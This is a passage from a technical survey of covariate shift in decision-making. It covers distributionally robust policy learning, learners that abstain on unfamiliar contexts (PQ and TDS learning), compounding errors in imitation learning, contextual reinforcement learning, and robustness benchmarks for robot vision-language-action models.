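Both kinds of set contain only contexts that occur in the source. A Wasserstein ball can also include nearby contexts that don't occur in the source, but the learner then has to assume something about the rewards in those contexts. If the reward under every policy changes by at most L per year of age, a ball of radius ρ years can lower any policy's value by at most Lρ. Subtracting Lρ from every policy's value gives a valid lower limit but leaves the ranking unchanged, so maximizing this limit selects the same policy as maximizing value on the source. Kallus raises this problem in his rejoinder and cites a theorem that one common method of training classifiers gives the same result with a Wasserstein ball as without it.

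*Contextual Optimization under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Chen and Wang, 2024) uses Wasserstein balls differently, to guard against errors in predicted outcomes when the decision-maker can see the new context but has few similar records. One ball surrounds an estimate based on similar past cases, which is reliable where data are plentiful. Another surrounds the prediction of a parametric model such as a linear regression, which extrapolates more steadily but may have the wrong form. The method considers only outcome distributions that lie in both balls. Suppose similar cases suggest an effect of −0.2 for a new patient, with a radius of 1, and a regression suggests −1, with a radius of 0.7. The balls overlap only for effects between −1.2 and −0.3, so the clinic should withhold treatment, although similar cases alone would have left the sign open. The method relies on both radii being large enough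 for the balls to contain the true distribution, and if the balls do not overlap, it has no distributions to consider.

### How large should the set be?

A larger set makes the worst case more pessimistic and harder to estimate. In Mandal's bound for a Kullback–Leibler ball of radius ρ, the main sampling error is proportional to e^ρ. A radius of 1.36, the divergence between the two clinics, multiplies this error by about 3.9, so the clinic needs about 15 times as many records for the same guarantee.

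Mandal proves that regret, measured by the worst-case score, can shrink faster than the usual 1/√n if few patients have effects close to zero and the policy class contains the oracle policy, which is best in every population. The faster rate therefore applies only when the same policy is best under both the robust and ordinary objectives, so it does not apply to the clinic that must treat everyone alike.

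Data from a few target patients can help set the radius. In Mo and colleagues' simulation with straight-line boundaries, a robust rule with a fixed radius did between 37% worse and 85% better than the ordinary rule, depending on the target. They then fitted rules for several radii and picked the one that did best in a simulated trial on 50 target patients. The chosen rule did between 2% worse and 82% better than the ordinary rule.

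When only target contexts are available, Mo and colleagues suggest judging the rules by treatment effects estimated in the source. This is less noisy than using 50 outcomes if covariate shift holds, but biased if it does not. In the two-group clinic, contexts alone may be enough. If 40 of 50 target patients are older, a 95% confidence interval for the older share runs from about 69% to 91%. All of it is above two-thirds, so a clinic that must make the same decision for everyone should treat nobody.

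This calculation replaces a set around the source with a much smaller one around the target sample, as Li and colleagues recommended in their discussion of Mo and colleagues' paper. Kallus agrees, but warns that a set large enough to contain the true target with 95% confidence may still be too cautious. A set can give a valid limit on a policy's value without containing the target distribution. Its radius can then generally be smaller by a factor of about the square root of the dimension, or about 10 with 100 covariates.

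### Robust estimates when rewards are uncertain

Guo and colleagues consider the worst case when estimating a policy's value. They assume that the analyst has a sample of target contexts but is uncertain about the rewards of actions that the source records rarely show in those contexts. They set up a game between a predictor and an imaginary adversary, who may choose any distribution of rewards that agrees with the source records on certain averages, such as the average squared reward. The predictor minimises its error on the target relative to a base guess that the analyst chooses in advance.

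The solution is a weighted average of the learned prediction and the base guess. The learned prediction's weight, relative to the base guess's, is proportional to the source-to-target density ratio, which is 1/80 for treated older patients under "treat everyone". Suppose the learned prediction for these patients is an effect of −1, the base guess is 0, and the two would have equal weight at a ratio of 1. The weighted average is then −(1/80)/(1/80 + 1), or about −0.01, so the method would predict almost no harm from treating older patients. The method is cautious only if the base guess is cautious, so a clinic worried about harm should choose a pessimistic base guess.

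The paper's error bound has the same dependence. If m is the share of target cases with some source coverage, the bound on the squared error is m times a term for the learned model plus (1 − m)H, where H limits the error of the base guess. With no older patients in the source, the bound for 80% of cases under "treat everyone" depends on H, which can't be checked against the source data.

Guo and colleagues tested the method on nine classification data sets that they turned into decision problems. When only the actions shifted, their estimators had the lowest error in more than 90% of 360 conditions. When the contexts shifted too, their estimators reportedly had the lowest error in 72% of 1,260 conditions, a figure that combines 78% when the analyst knew the density ratio and 68% when the analyst had to estimate it. These counts compare the best of three estimators from each family, but an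 analyst could not identify the best one without already knowing the quantity being estimated.

When the density ratios were known, the version that corrected for context shift was best in 607 conditions, and the version that corrected only for action shift was best in 372. When the ratios were estimated, the counts were 161 and 690. Correcting for context shift can therefore do more harm than good when the density ratio is hard to estimate.

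### Two ways to refuse

A base guess still produces an answer for patients unlike any in the records. No learner can guarantee good decisions for these patients from source data alone, so another approach is to let the learner refuse to decide. Two models from learning theory formalize this approach. Both assume that an unknown rule f in a known class C gives the right action in every context, and that the learner sees contexts from both the source and the target but right actions only for the source.

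A PQ learner, named after the two distributions, refuses individual contexts. It outputs a rule h and a selector g, where g(x) = 1 means that it applies h to x and g(x) = 0 means that it refuses. As Klivans and colleagues state the definition, both of these conditions must hold with probability at least 1 − δ:

- **Accuracy:** Pr_Q[f(x) ≠ h(x) and g(x) = 1] ≤ ε.
- **Rejection rate:** Pr_P[g(x) = 0] ≤ ε.

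A TDS learner (for "testable learning with distribution shift") accepts or rejects the target sample as a whole, and returns a rule h if it accepts. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must satisfy:

- **Soundness:** if it accepts, Pr_Q[f(x) ≠ h(x)] ≤ ε.
- **Completeness:** if P = Q, it accepts.

The PQ conditions limit errors in the target but refusals in the source. Kalai and Kanade explain that no learner can guarantee few refusals in the target, because the target may have nothing in common with the source. They do show that the target refusal rate is at most ε plus the total variation distance between source and target. For the clinic, that distance is 0.7. With ε = 0.1, the learner may refuse every older patient, because they make up only 10% of the source. It then refuses 80% of the target, which equals the limit.

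The accuracy condition is also weaker than it looks, because it counts errors as a share of all target patients. If ε is 0.05 and the learner refuses to decide for 90% of them, half of the decisions it makes could be wrong.

A TDS learner has even more freedom to refuse, since it may reject any target that differs at all from the source. But checking whether the two distributions match can take exponentially many samples when there are many covariates, so a useful TDS learner has to test only the differences that could cause its rule to fail.

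### Disagreement as a reason to refuse

A learner can find uncertain contexts by comparing the rules that fit its source data. If all of these rules give the same action in a context, that action must be right, because the correct rule f is one of them. This holds even if no source patient had that context. If the rules give different actions, the source data do not determine which is right.

In the earlier clinic example, every younger source patient walks in and every older one has a referral, so "treat the younger" and "treat the walk-ins" both fit the records. In the target, where half of each age group walks in, the two rules give different decisions for younger patients with referrals (10% of the target) and older walk-ins (40%). A learner that refuses these patients makes no errors in the target and refuses nobody in the source, so it meets both PQ conditions with ε = 0. If refused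 patients go untreated, its target value is 0.2, compared with −0.2 for "treat the walk-ins" and 0.4 for "treat the younger".

Refusing every context where any two rules that fit the source data disagree can be far too cautious when the class of rules is large and the sample is small. To avoid this, the first PQ algorithm, by Goldwasser and colleagues in 2020, trains a rule, finds another that agrees with it on the source but often disagrees on the target, refuses the contexts where they differ, and repeats.

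*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) studies policies that imitate an expert and may stop partway through a task. Its algorithm stops as soon as any member of a committee of rules disagrees with the policy. The committee can be small. If 20 members and one challenger are drawn at random from the same collection of rules that fit the source data, then by symmetry the challenger has at most a 1 in 21 chance of being the only one to disagree with the policy in a given context. A result from game theory extends this bound to every rule that fits the data, including the expert's own, if the learner draws the committee from a suitable distribution. The committee's size depends on the error the learner will tolerate, not on the number of rules in the class.

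Kalai and Kanade's Slice-and-Dice algorithm trains a single rule instead of searching for alternatives. It separates the contexts where the rule treats from those where it does not, then looks within each group for contexts that clearly come from the target. It refuses those while limiting how many source contexts it refuses.

### When can a computer find what to refuse?

Even with enough data, a learner may need an impractical amount of computing time to decide what to refuse. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) gives TDS algorithms that are efficient for any target when the source has certain simple forms. The algorithms cover halfspaces, which divide contexts by a flat boundary, when the source is Gaussian, and decision trees when each source context is a list of independent yes-or-no answers, with yes and no equally likely.

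One method compares moments, which are averages of products of covariates, such as the average of age times blood pressure. The learner rejects the target if any moment up to a chosen degree differs too much from its source value. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial to the source data and treats wherever the polynomial is positive. This works for rules that polynomials approximate closely from above and below. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so if enough moments match, polynomials that nearly agree in the source also nearly agree in the target. The number of moments to compare grows quickly with the degree, and 20 covariates already have 10,625 moments of degree four or less.

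If no rule in the class is right everywhere, the bound on target error also includes a multiple of λ, the lowest combined source and target error of any rule in the class. The paper proves that no TDS learner can avoid this. For the clinic with two uniform rules, λ is 0.9, so the bound is too high to be useful.

PQ learning and TDS learning are equally hard, up to polynomial factors, when the learner must cope with every source distribution. It is easy to build a TDS learner from a PQ learner by counting refusals in the target sample and rejecting the whole sample if there are too many. Building a PQ learner from a TDS learner looks harder, because a PQ learner must make a judgment about each patient, but Klivans and colleagues proved in 2026 that this is also possible.

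In the proof, if the TDS learner accepts the target, its rule already meets the PQ conditions without refusing anyone. If it often rejects, its decisions distinguish the two populations. Suppose it accepts a sample of 1,000 source contexts 50 percentage points more often than a sample of 1,000 target contexts. If the source contexts are replaced with target ones, one at a time, at least one replacement must lower the chance of acceptance by at least 0.05 percentage points. That replacement gives a very weak test of whether a single context came from the source or the target.

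The algorithm combines many such tests to divide the contexts into regions, and runs the TDS learner again within each. It stops dividing a region in any of three cases:

- The TDS learner accepts the region, so the algorithm uses the rule it returns.
- Almost no source contexts fall in the region, so the algorithm refuses everyone there.
- Almost no target contexts fall in the region, so any action will do.

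The proof does not turn the 2024 algorithms into PQ learners, because the TDS learner has to work on each region separately and a Gaussian distribution restricted to one region is no longer Gaussian. The number of rounds required also grows with the square of the sample size, to about a million for 1,000 contexts.

Kalai and Kanade had already shown that PQ learning is as hard as learning when an adversary may corrupt some of the labels and the learner must almost never make one kind of mistake. Together with the equivalence, this implies that TDS learning of halfspaces with error ε, for arbitrary sources, is at least as hard as learning rules that combine about 1/ε halfspaces. When Klivans and colleagues wrote, it was not known whether a polynomial-time algorithm could learn combinations of even two halfspaces. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, none can learn combinations of many.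 An efficient method for TDS learning of halfspaces therefore probably needs either a well-behaved source or another kind of data.

Klivans and colleagues show that label queries are enough. Before seeing the target, the learner may choose any context, real or invented, and ask for the right action there. For a boundary through the origin, it queries random points around the origin, reverses the sign of each "do not treat" point, and averages them all. The average is perpendicular to the boundary, so the learner can classify every context that lies clearly to one side and refuse the rest. Many source contexts may lie close to the boundary, so it rescales the ones it refused to bring some of them clearly to one side, and repeats until it has classified nearly all source contexts.

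With 20 covariates and ε = 0.1, this takes at most about 240 rounds, but the constants in the proof require about 40 million queries per round. Practical versions might need far fewer queries. A more basic problem in a clinic is that a query could describe a patient who does not exist, and the outcome of one treatment would not reveal the right action. Queries are more realistic when a simulator or an expert can answer them.

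### What refusal costs a policy

PQ and TDS learning account for how often a learner refuses, but not for the consequences of refusing. After a refusal, a clinic still has to decide what to do with the patient, such as leaving them untreated or referring them to a specialist, so refusing is another action with its own reward.

Suppose the source has no older patients, and treatment either lowers an older patient's outcome by 1 or raises it by 2. Without refusal, the lowest worst-case regret was 0.53 in a target where 80% of patients are older. Now suppose the clinic can refer older patients to a specialist who always makes the right choice, but each referral counts as a loss of k. Referring all of them gives a regret of 0.8k whichever effect is true, which is better only if k is below about 0.67. If refusal means no treatment, it gives no new protection, because the result is the same as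 under "treat the younger only".

Some errors also do more harm than others. A 1% error rate limits regret to 0.02 if no mistake loses more than 2 points, but to 0.5 if a mistake can lose 50, as with the drug allergy in the earlier example. A policy should therefore refuse more readily where a wrong action could do serious harm.

Noisy rewards make refusal more common because the clinic can rarely tell exactly which rules fit its records. In the trial with 100 older patients, the estimated effect on that group had a standard error of 1.0. If the estimate is −1, the 95% interval runs from about −3 to +1, so the clinic cannot rule out either action. A policy that refuses whenever the interval includes zero would refuse to decide for every older patient, or 80% of the target. With four times as many records and the same estimate, the interval's upper end would fall just below zero and the policy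 could decide for all of them. More source records can reduce refusals caused by a shortage of data, but not those that occur because the source lacks a group altogether.

Goel and colleagues count costs only until the policy stops. They require the policy to stop rarely in the source and to have low regret in the target before it stops. They acknowledge that a policy that always stops is "trivially sound but useless". Their example is a self-driving car that learned on dry roads and pulls over in a blizzard. The guarantee does not cover the cost of the unfinished journey, or the danger if there is nowhere safe to pull over.

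## What changes when decisions come in sequence?

A policy that decides once per patient doesn't influence which patient comes next, but a policy that adjusts a patient's dose every day influences its own next input, because today's dose affects tomorrow's blood pressure. In such tasks, researchers call the input at each step the state, which takes the place of the context x. The horizon H is the number of decisions in one run.

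When decisions come in sequence, covariate shift can arise in two ways. The policy's own mistakes can lead it to states that are rare or missing in its training data, even if the clinic and its patients stay the same. Something fixed before the first decision, such as the length of a pole that a robot has to balance, can also differ between training and use.

### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar states

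Most work on the effects of a policy's own mistakes concerns imitation learning, where a policy learns from an expert's recorded demonstrations. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. The source distribution is then how often the expert visits each state, and the target distribution is how often the learned policy does. The expert would act the same way in any given state under both distributions.

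Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the horizon. Let ε be the policy's average error rate, the share of the expert's states in which it chooses a different action, and suppose that each step costs between 0 and 1. Until its first mistake, the policy visits the same states as the expert. The chance that this mistake comes at step t is therefore at most ε_t, the error rate on the states that the expert visits at that step. From then on, the policy can lose at most 1 at each of the H − t + 1 steps that are left. The expected extra cost is at most

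Σ ε_t (H − t + 1) ≤ H Σ ε_t = εH².

With H = 100 and ε = 0.0001, the limit is 1. If the 100 decisions were separate, the same error rate would produce εH = 0.01 mistakes on average.

Suppose the clinic adjusts doses for 100 days. The doctors always kept patients within a safe range of blood pressure, so their records contain no examples of bringing a patient back into it, and a single wrong dose leaves the patient outside it for good. If a policy errs with probability 0.0001 each day, the expected number of days outside the range is about 0.5. Over 200 days it is about 2.0, four times as many. If the average error rate over the 100 days stays the same but all the errors happen on the first day, with probability 0.01, the expected number reaches the limit of 1, because each error then leaves the patient outside the range for all 100 days.

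### Training on the policy's own states

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which collects expert advice on the states that the learned policy visits:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains a first policy on the recorded states and actions.
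2. The learner runs its current policy and records the states it reaches. In early rounds, the expert may take some of the actions.
3. The expert says what to do in each of these states.
4. The learner adds the answers to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on everything.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 many times, the learner keeps the policy that does best in validation.

To see why this helps, suppose the policy makes the first t decisions and the expert makes the rest. Moving the handover one step later changes the cost only if the two disagree at that step, and then raises it by at most u, the largest extra cost of one wrong action when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Over all H steps, the total increase is at most uεH, where ε is now the error rate on the policy's own states.

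If a doctor could correct any wrong dose by the next day, u would be about 1 and the limit 0.01. If a wrong dose does permanent harm, u can be as high as 100 and the limit is again 1. Expert advice therefore helps most when the expert can recover from the policy's mistakes. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues cite a proof that, unless such recovery is assumed, worst-case loss grows with H² even for a learner that can question the expert throughout.

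The comparison between 1 and 0.01 also assumes that the policy can reach the same error rate on its own states as on the expert's. Its own states may be harder, since a restricted policy class that imitates doctors well on ordinary patients may not also fit unusual ones. DAgger's guarantee depends on the error of the best policy in the class on all the states collected. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to H, at least one of the trained policies has an error on its own states within about 1/H of that error. This version of the theorem assumes unlimited runs in each round and a strongly convex loss, meaning one that curves upwards at a fixed rate or faster.

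In experiments with a racing game and Super Mario Bros., DAgger did better than earlier methods. But it needs an expert who can say what to do in the states that come up while the learned policy is in control. To collect those states, a clinic would have to let an imperfect policy choose patients' doses.

### When recorded demonstrations are enough

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a self-driving car that receives its own previous action as an input. Human drivers who are braking usually keep braking, so in the recordings the previous action predicts the next one almost perfectly. A policy that relies on this pattern does well on held-out recordings, but once it brakes by mistake, it keeps braking.

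Earlier researchers had attributed such failures to policies that misidentify the causes of the expert's actions. Spencer and colleagues argue that the problem is covariate shift, because the policy observes all the relevant variables. With unlimited and varied data, and a class that contains the expert's policy, cloning would recover the expert's rule. They distinguish three regimes:

| Regime | Does the class contain the expert's policy? | Does the expert visit every state the learned policy visits? | Limit on the extra cost of cloning |
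|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not necessary | 0 with unlimited data |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, with a density ratio of at most C | The smaller of uCεH and εH² |
| Hard | No | No | εH² |

If C = 8, as at the two-group clinic, and u = 1, the limit is 0.08 in the Goldilocks regime and 1 in the hard regime. In the hard regime, the demonstrations don't cover some of the states the policy reaches, so only further contact with the expert can help.

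In the Goldilocks regime, the learner can correct for the shift without asking the expert again. The correction needs a sample of target states, but these depend on the policy that the learner is still training. Spencer and colleagues' method, ALICE, uses a simulator to get around this circularity. In one version, the learner trains a policy for the first step, runs it in the simulator to find out which states occur at the second step, corrects the loss on the expert's data to match them, and repeats this with a new policy for each step. Another version alternates between training a single policy and simulating it. Under varying assumptions, these methods reduce the limit to order εH.

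Spencer and colleagues suspect that many real problems fall in the Goldilocks regime, but they found that the benchmarks commonly used to test imitation methods fall in the easy regime, and that plain cloning did very well on them. Success on those benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a method can handle compounding errors.

### Discrete actions and whole runs

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that in the easy regime, even a limited number of demonstrations can be enough for long tasks. The analysis considers complete runs instead of single steps. Let ρ be the probability that an expert run includes at least one state where the learned policy would act differently. A run by the learned policy has the same probability of including a disagreement, because the two runs are identical until the first one. A learner can therefore measure ρ on the expert's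 states without correcting for the shift. If the total reward of a run lies between 0 and R, the policy loses at most about Rρ.

The older argument limits the error rate per step and multiplies it by H to limit ρ. Foster and colleagues limit ρ directly by training with log loss, which adds up −ln π(a|x) for all the expert's actions in a run. Suppose the expert's policy is deterministic and belongs to a finite class of |Π| policies. With n demonstrated runs, the regret relative to the expert is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

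8R ln(2|Π|/δ) / n.

With a million policies, 10,000 runs and 95% confidence, this is 1.4% of R, whether each run has ten steps or ten thousand. This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's result. A policy with an error rate of 0.0001 per step can still lose a total of 1 over 100 steps, but training with log loss on enough complete runs makes it unlikely that a run contains any errors.

This bound is independent of the horizon only if the total reward R does not grow with H and the policy uses the same parameters at every step. If every step can earn up to 1, R equals H and the bound grows in proportion to H. A separate rule for each of 100 days makes ln|Π| 100 times as large, and the bound grows with H² again if every step can earn up to 1. If the expert sometimes acts at random, the regret generally shrinks only as fast as 1/√n.

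Foster and colleagues also prove that no method can do better in general when steps share parameters. They construct a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies where every learner's regret is at least a constant times H/n, even if the learner can consult the expert and the expert can recover from any mistake. DAgger can still help if each step has its own rule. It may also help if the policy class does not contain the expert's policy, a case this comparison excludes.

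In experiments with a simulated two-legged walker and the Atari game BeamRider, longer horizons did not increase the cloned policy's regret as a share of the possible reward. Results for text generation were similar but less clear.

### Continuous actions

The argument about whole runs requires the policy to match the expert exactly throughout most runs. That is realistic when the policy chooses whether to treat, but not when it sets a dose or a motor's force. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, point out that a learner with n noiseless examples of a smooth function can predict it to within about 1/n and still almost never get a value exactly right. Every run then contains disagreements, so ρ is 1 and the bound is useless.

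They prove that small errors can then grow exponentially with the horizon, even in stable systems, where the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially. Their proof starts from a pair of two-dimensional linear systems. A simple version of the idea describes a machine by two numbers, x and y, and its control input by u. The learner does not know which of two systems it is controlling:

- System 1: next x = 1.2x − y + u, next y = 0.5x + 0.2y
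- System 2: next x = −1.2x − y + u, next y = 0.5x + 0.2y

Both systems are stable when u = 0. The expert uses u = y − 1.2x in system 1 and u = y + 1.2x in system 2, which makes the next x zero. If every demonstration starts at x = 0, x stays there and the expert's action is always u = y. The demonstrations are then the same in both systems and don't show how to respond when x is not zero.

A smooth imitator that has learned u = y at x = 0 will respond to a small x with roughly u = y + gx, for some number g. Each step multiplies an error in x by 1.2 + g in system 1 and by −1.2 + g in system 2. Whatever g is, at least one of these factors has an absolute value of 1.2 or more, so in that system an error grows by at least 20% per step, or about 9,100-fold in 50 steps. Leaving u at zero would be safe in both systems, but x would then move away from zero whenever y was not zero, and the expert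 never lets that happen.

The full proof adds a component to the expert's rule that no learner can recover exactly from a finite number of demonstrations, so there is always a small error to amplify. The theorem applies to every imitator whose average action varies smoothly with the state and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. Such an imitator can have a small error on the expert's states, but in the worst case its error when it runs the system is larger by a factor of order 1.05^H, up to a fixed cap. The value of 1.05^H is about 131 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. The theorem restricts only the form of the policy, so it also covers more elaborate training methods, including those with access to the reward, as long as they cannot interact further with the system.

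There are several ways to avoid this growth:

- **Action chunks.** The policy plans several actions at once and carries them out without looking at the state again, so the system's own stability can reduce errors in the meantime. In the example, an imitator can use the current y to plan the four actions y, 0.2y, 0.04y and 0.008y. Over those four steps, an error in x shrinks to about 10% of its size in system 1 and 38% in system 2.
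- **Randomness that depends on the state.** If the imitator chooses between the two experts' rules by coin toss at each step, it either removes an error in x or multiplies it by 2.4. An error has only about a one in a thousand chance of surviving ten steps, though a surviving error will be very large. Diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, can represent such choices.
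- **Spread-out demonstrations.** If some demonstrations start away from x = 0, they show how the expert responds there. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning works well when the expert's data are spread widely enough and the expert's policy stabilises the system. One way to get such data is to add noise to the expert's actions during recording.

In general, randomness is only a partial remedy. The paper proves that, for a broad class of smooth random policies, the error either still grows exponentially or shrinks more slowly with additional data than the error on the expert's states. If the system may be unstable, no method that learns only from ordinary demonstrations can avoid exponential growth in the worst case. A learner given the system's dynamics can in principle avoid this growth by choosing only among policies that keep the system stable.

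Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a stable system built to be difficult, and measured how far each policy strayed in a direction the expert never moves. Errors compounded badly for a cloned network trained on squared error. A diffusion policy that chose one action at a time did better, and choosing actions in chunks of four or eight improved it further. Taking random actions or no action caused larger errors at first, but these errors did not accumulate, and both approaches ended up straying less than any learned policy. That does not make them good imitators, because the measure does not capture whether a policy does anything useful in other directions.

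Simchowitz and colleagues' result describes a worst case. The simulated walker in Foster and colleagues' experiments also has continuous actions, but its regret did not increase with the horizon. Still, the result may explain why action chunks and diffusion policies succeed in robotics. Researchers usually justify these techniques by pointing out that human demonstrators perform the same task in different ways. In Simchowitz and colleagues' problem, the techniques helped imitate an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation.

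### A context that selects the whole environment

A robot that has learned to balance one pole may later have to balance a longer one. The pole's length stays fixed during a run but affects every step of it. A contextual Markov decision process describes such problems as a family of environments, one for each context c. The context determines the rewards and how each state and action lead to the next state. Under covariate shift, the mix of contexts changes, but each context still produces the same environment.

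If the policy can neither observe the context nor infer it from earlier steps, the problem is concept shift rather than covariate shift, as in the example of the clinic that did not record age.

Cho, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Model-Based Transfer Learning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning*, define the generalisation gap for a policy π_c that trained in context c and now has to work in context c′ as

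gap = |J(π_c, c) − J(π_c, c′)|,

where J is the average total reward. This compares values, not regrets, so even an oracle policy can have a gap, as "treat the younger only" does at the two-group clinic.

In Cartpole, a standard task in which a moving cart must balance a pole, the policies' performance generally fell as the target context moved away from the training context. Cho and colleagues model this fall as a straight line, although they acknowledge the real curves are not quite straight. Their method trains one policy at a time. It predicts how well training would go in each context, subtracts the expected fall in performance on other contexts, and trains next in the context that should most improve the average over all contexts. Each target context uses whichever trained policy does best there.

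They tested the method with 40 to 100 contexts per problem. In the control problems, the context was a physical quantity that ranged from a tenth to ten times its usual value. The table gives average scores, with each context scored from 0 to 1.

| Problem and varying quantity | Separate policy for each context | One policy for all contexts | 15 policies, random contexts | 15 policies, chosen contexts |
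|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, mass of cart | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cartpole, length of pole | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Cartpole, mass of pole | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Average of 12 control problems | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Average of 10 traffic problems | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

Policies trained and tested in the same context faced no shift, but on average they did worse than the best of 15 policies trained in other contexts. Training was unreliable, and in these problems a failed training run often hurt performance more than a change of context did. Choosing the training contexts carefully raised average performance by only about 0.01 over choosing them at random. Most of the benefit came from having several policies and picking the best one for each target, which requires trying them there. That is easy in a simulator, but a clinic would have to try up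 to 15 policies on its own patients.

### Using known physics to reach new contexts

Sometimes a learner has data from only one context but knows how the context enters the equations of motion. In *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025) use this knowledge to predict what would have happened in nearby contexts.

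The Bellman equation states that the value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The context-enhanced Bellman equation modifies this by replacing the rewards and transitions of a new context c with linear approximations based on the training context c₀. If the true functions are smooth enough and the future is discounted strongly enough, the error in an action's value is at most a constant times the squared distance between c and c₀.

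In practice, the method alters recorded data. Suppose a falling object gains 0.98 metres per second in a tenth of a second, under gravity of 9.8 metres per second squared. If gravity were 10.8, the object would gain another 0.1 metres per second, so the learner can add 0.1 to the recorded speed and train on the result as if it came from an environment with that gravity. The correction is exact here because speed depends linearly on gravity, but it would only be approximate for a nonlinear relation.

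Chapman and colleagues compared the new method with ordinary training in one context and with domain randomisation, which trains in real nearby contexts. On a pendulum task with varying gravity and target positions, the new method and domain randomisation both consistently did better than ordinary training, and for some targets the new method was clearly better than domain randomisation. With a simulated cheetah that had to run at a given speed, both were nearly as good at speeds between 0 and 2 as in the training context, while ordinary training got worse. But above a speed of 2.6, ordinary training did best. With a simulated ant that had to run in a given direction, the new method roughly matched domain randomisation but did worse in one range of directions.

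The single training context does not show how the environment would change, so the method gets that information from the known derivatives, which play the same role as doctors' knowledge of how quickly a treatment's effect can change with age. The method also requires that the policy observe the context, and the data-altering version assumes that an action's result does not depend on chance.

### Logged data from several environments

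Many organisations have records from several environments but cannot experiment in any of them. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that such records can mislead a learner if the runs are not labelled by environment. The combined data then look exactly like data from a single average environment, and standard methods learn the best policy for that average environment, even though it may not exist.

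Their example has two environments and three actions. Each outer action works in one environment, and the people who collected the data nearly always used the one that worked. In the combined records, both outer actions always earn 1 and the middle action earns 0. But across the two environments, a policy that uses the outer actions earns 0 on average, while the middle action earns 0.5. This is hidden confounding, like the unrecorded frailty in the earlier clinic example.

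When the records do identify the environment, Wang and colleagues estimate each policy's value separately in every environment, subtract a margin for uncertainty, and choose the policy with the highest average. Their limit on the chosen policy's regret has one term that depends on the number of environments and another that depends on how well the data from each environment cover the states a good policy would visit. If the data collectors explored thoroughly, then, ignoring logarithmic factors, quadrupling the number of environments halves the first term, and quadrupling the number of runs in each environment halves the second. More runs from the same environments cannot reduce the first term.

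This theorem assumes that the training environments are drawn independently from the same distribution as the test environments, so it does not cover covariate shift between environments. The test environments are unfamiliar only because the training sample was limited.

### Benchmarks with too few environments

Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, describe the usual set-up for experiments on generalisation, in which the training and test contexts do not overlap but come from the same distribution. They call this in-distribution generalisation. An earlier paper from the same group, *Explore-Go* (2024), names Procgen and Minigrid, two popular collections of simulated games and mazes, as benchmarks with several such environments.

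When performance drops on such a benchmark, the cause is too few training environments, not a difference between P and Q. Drawing more training environments from the same distribution should shrink the gap. This would help the pole-balancing robot much less if its new poles were longer than nearly all the poles in the training distribution. Chapman and colleagues' tests do involve a shift, because they train policies in one context and then use them in others.

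A policy trained in too few environments can still fail under covariate shift. Weltevrede and colleagues built a small cross-shaped maze with four training contexts, each with its own starting position and background colour. Along the best routes, the colour perfectly predicts the right action, so a policy can succeed in training by responding to the colour alone. A policy trained with a standard learning algorithm did poorly when the background had a new colour.

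Their remedy, Explore-Go, starts each training run with a period of pure exploration, so that the policy has to reach the goal from many positions. Each colour then occurs with several correct actions, so it no longer predicts which one to take. In the maze, the resulting policies performed much better with the new colour, although training still used only the original four environments.

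## How much do current robot policies and language models lose in new contexts?

Large robot policies can fail in new contexts just as small maze policies do. Most of the evidence comes from vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Researchers usually test them on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with 40 tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bowl on a plate. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test scenes have the same instructions, objects and surroundings as the training scenes, and that the objects start in only slightly different positions. A standard LIBERO score is therefore close to a measure of performance on source contexts.

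### Moving the camera or the arm

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models on scenes that differed from the standard ones in one of seven ways. They moved the main camera, changed the arm's starting pose, reworded the instruction, altered the lighting, changed the background textures, added image noise, or added and shifted objects. The table gives success rates in percent for five of the models.

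| Model | Standard | Camera | Starting pose | Instruction | Lighting | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 |

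Averaged across all ten models, moving the camera lowered the success rate by 62 percentage points, changing the starting pose lowered it by 60, and changing the background lowered it by 23. Scores on the standard test predicted these losses poorly. UniVLA and OpenVLA-OFT scored within two points of each other on that test but 55 points apart when the camera was moved.

Some of the changes were large, although Fei and colleagues call them modest. The camera could move to twice its normal distance or swing around the scene within a cone of up to 75 degrees. A new starting pose directly changes only the first state of a run, but errors can then compound and take the arm further from the states in its training data.

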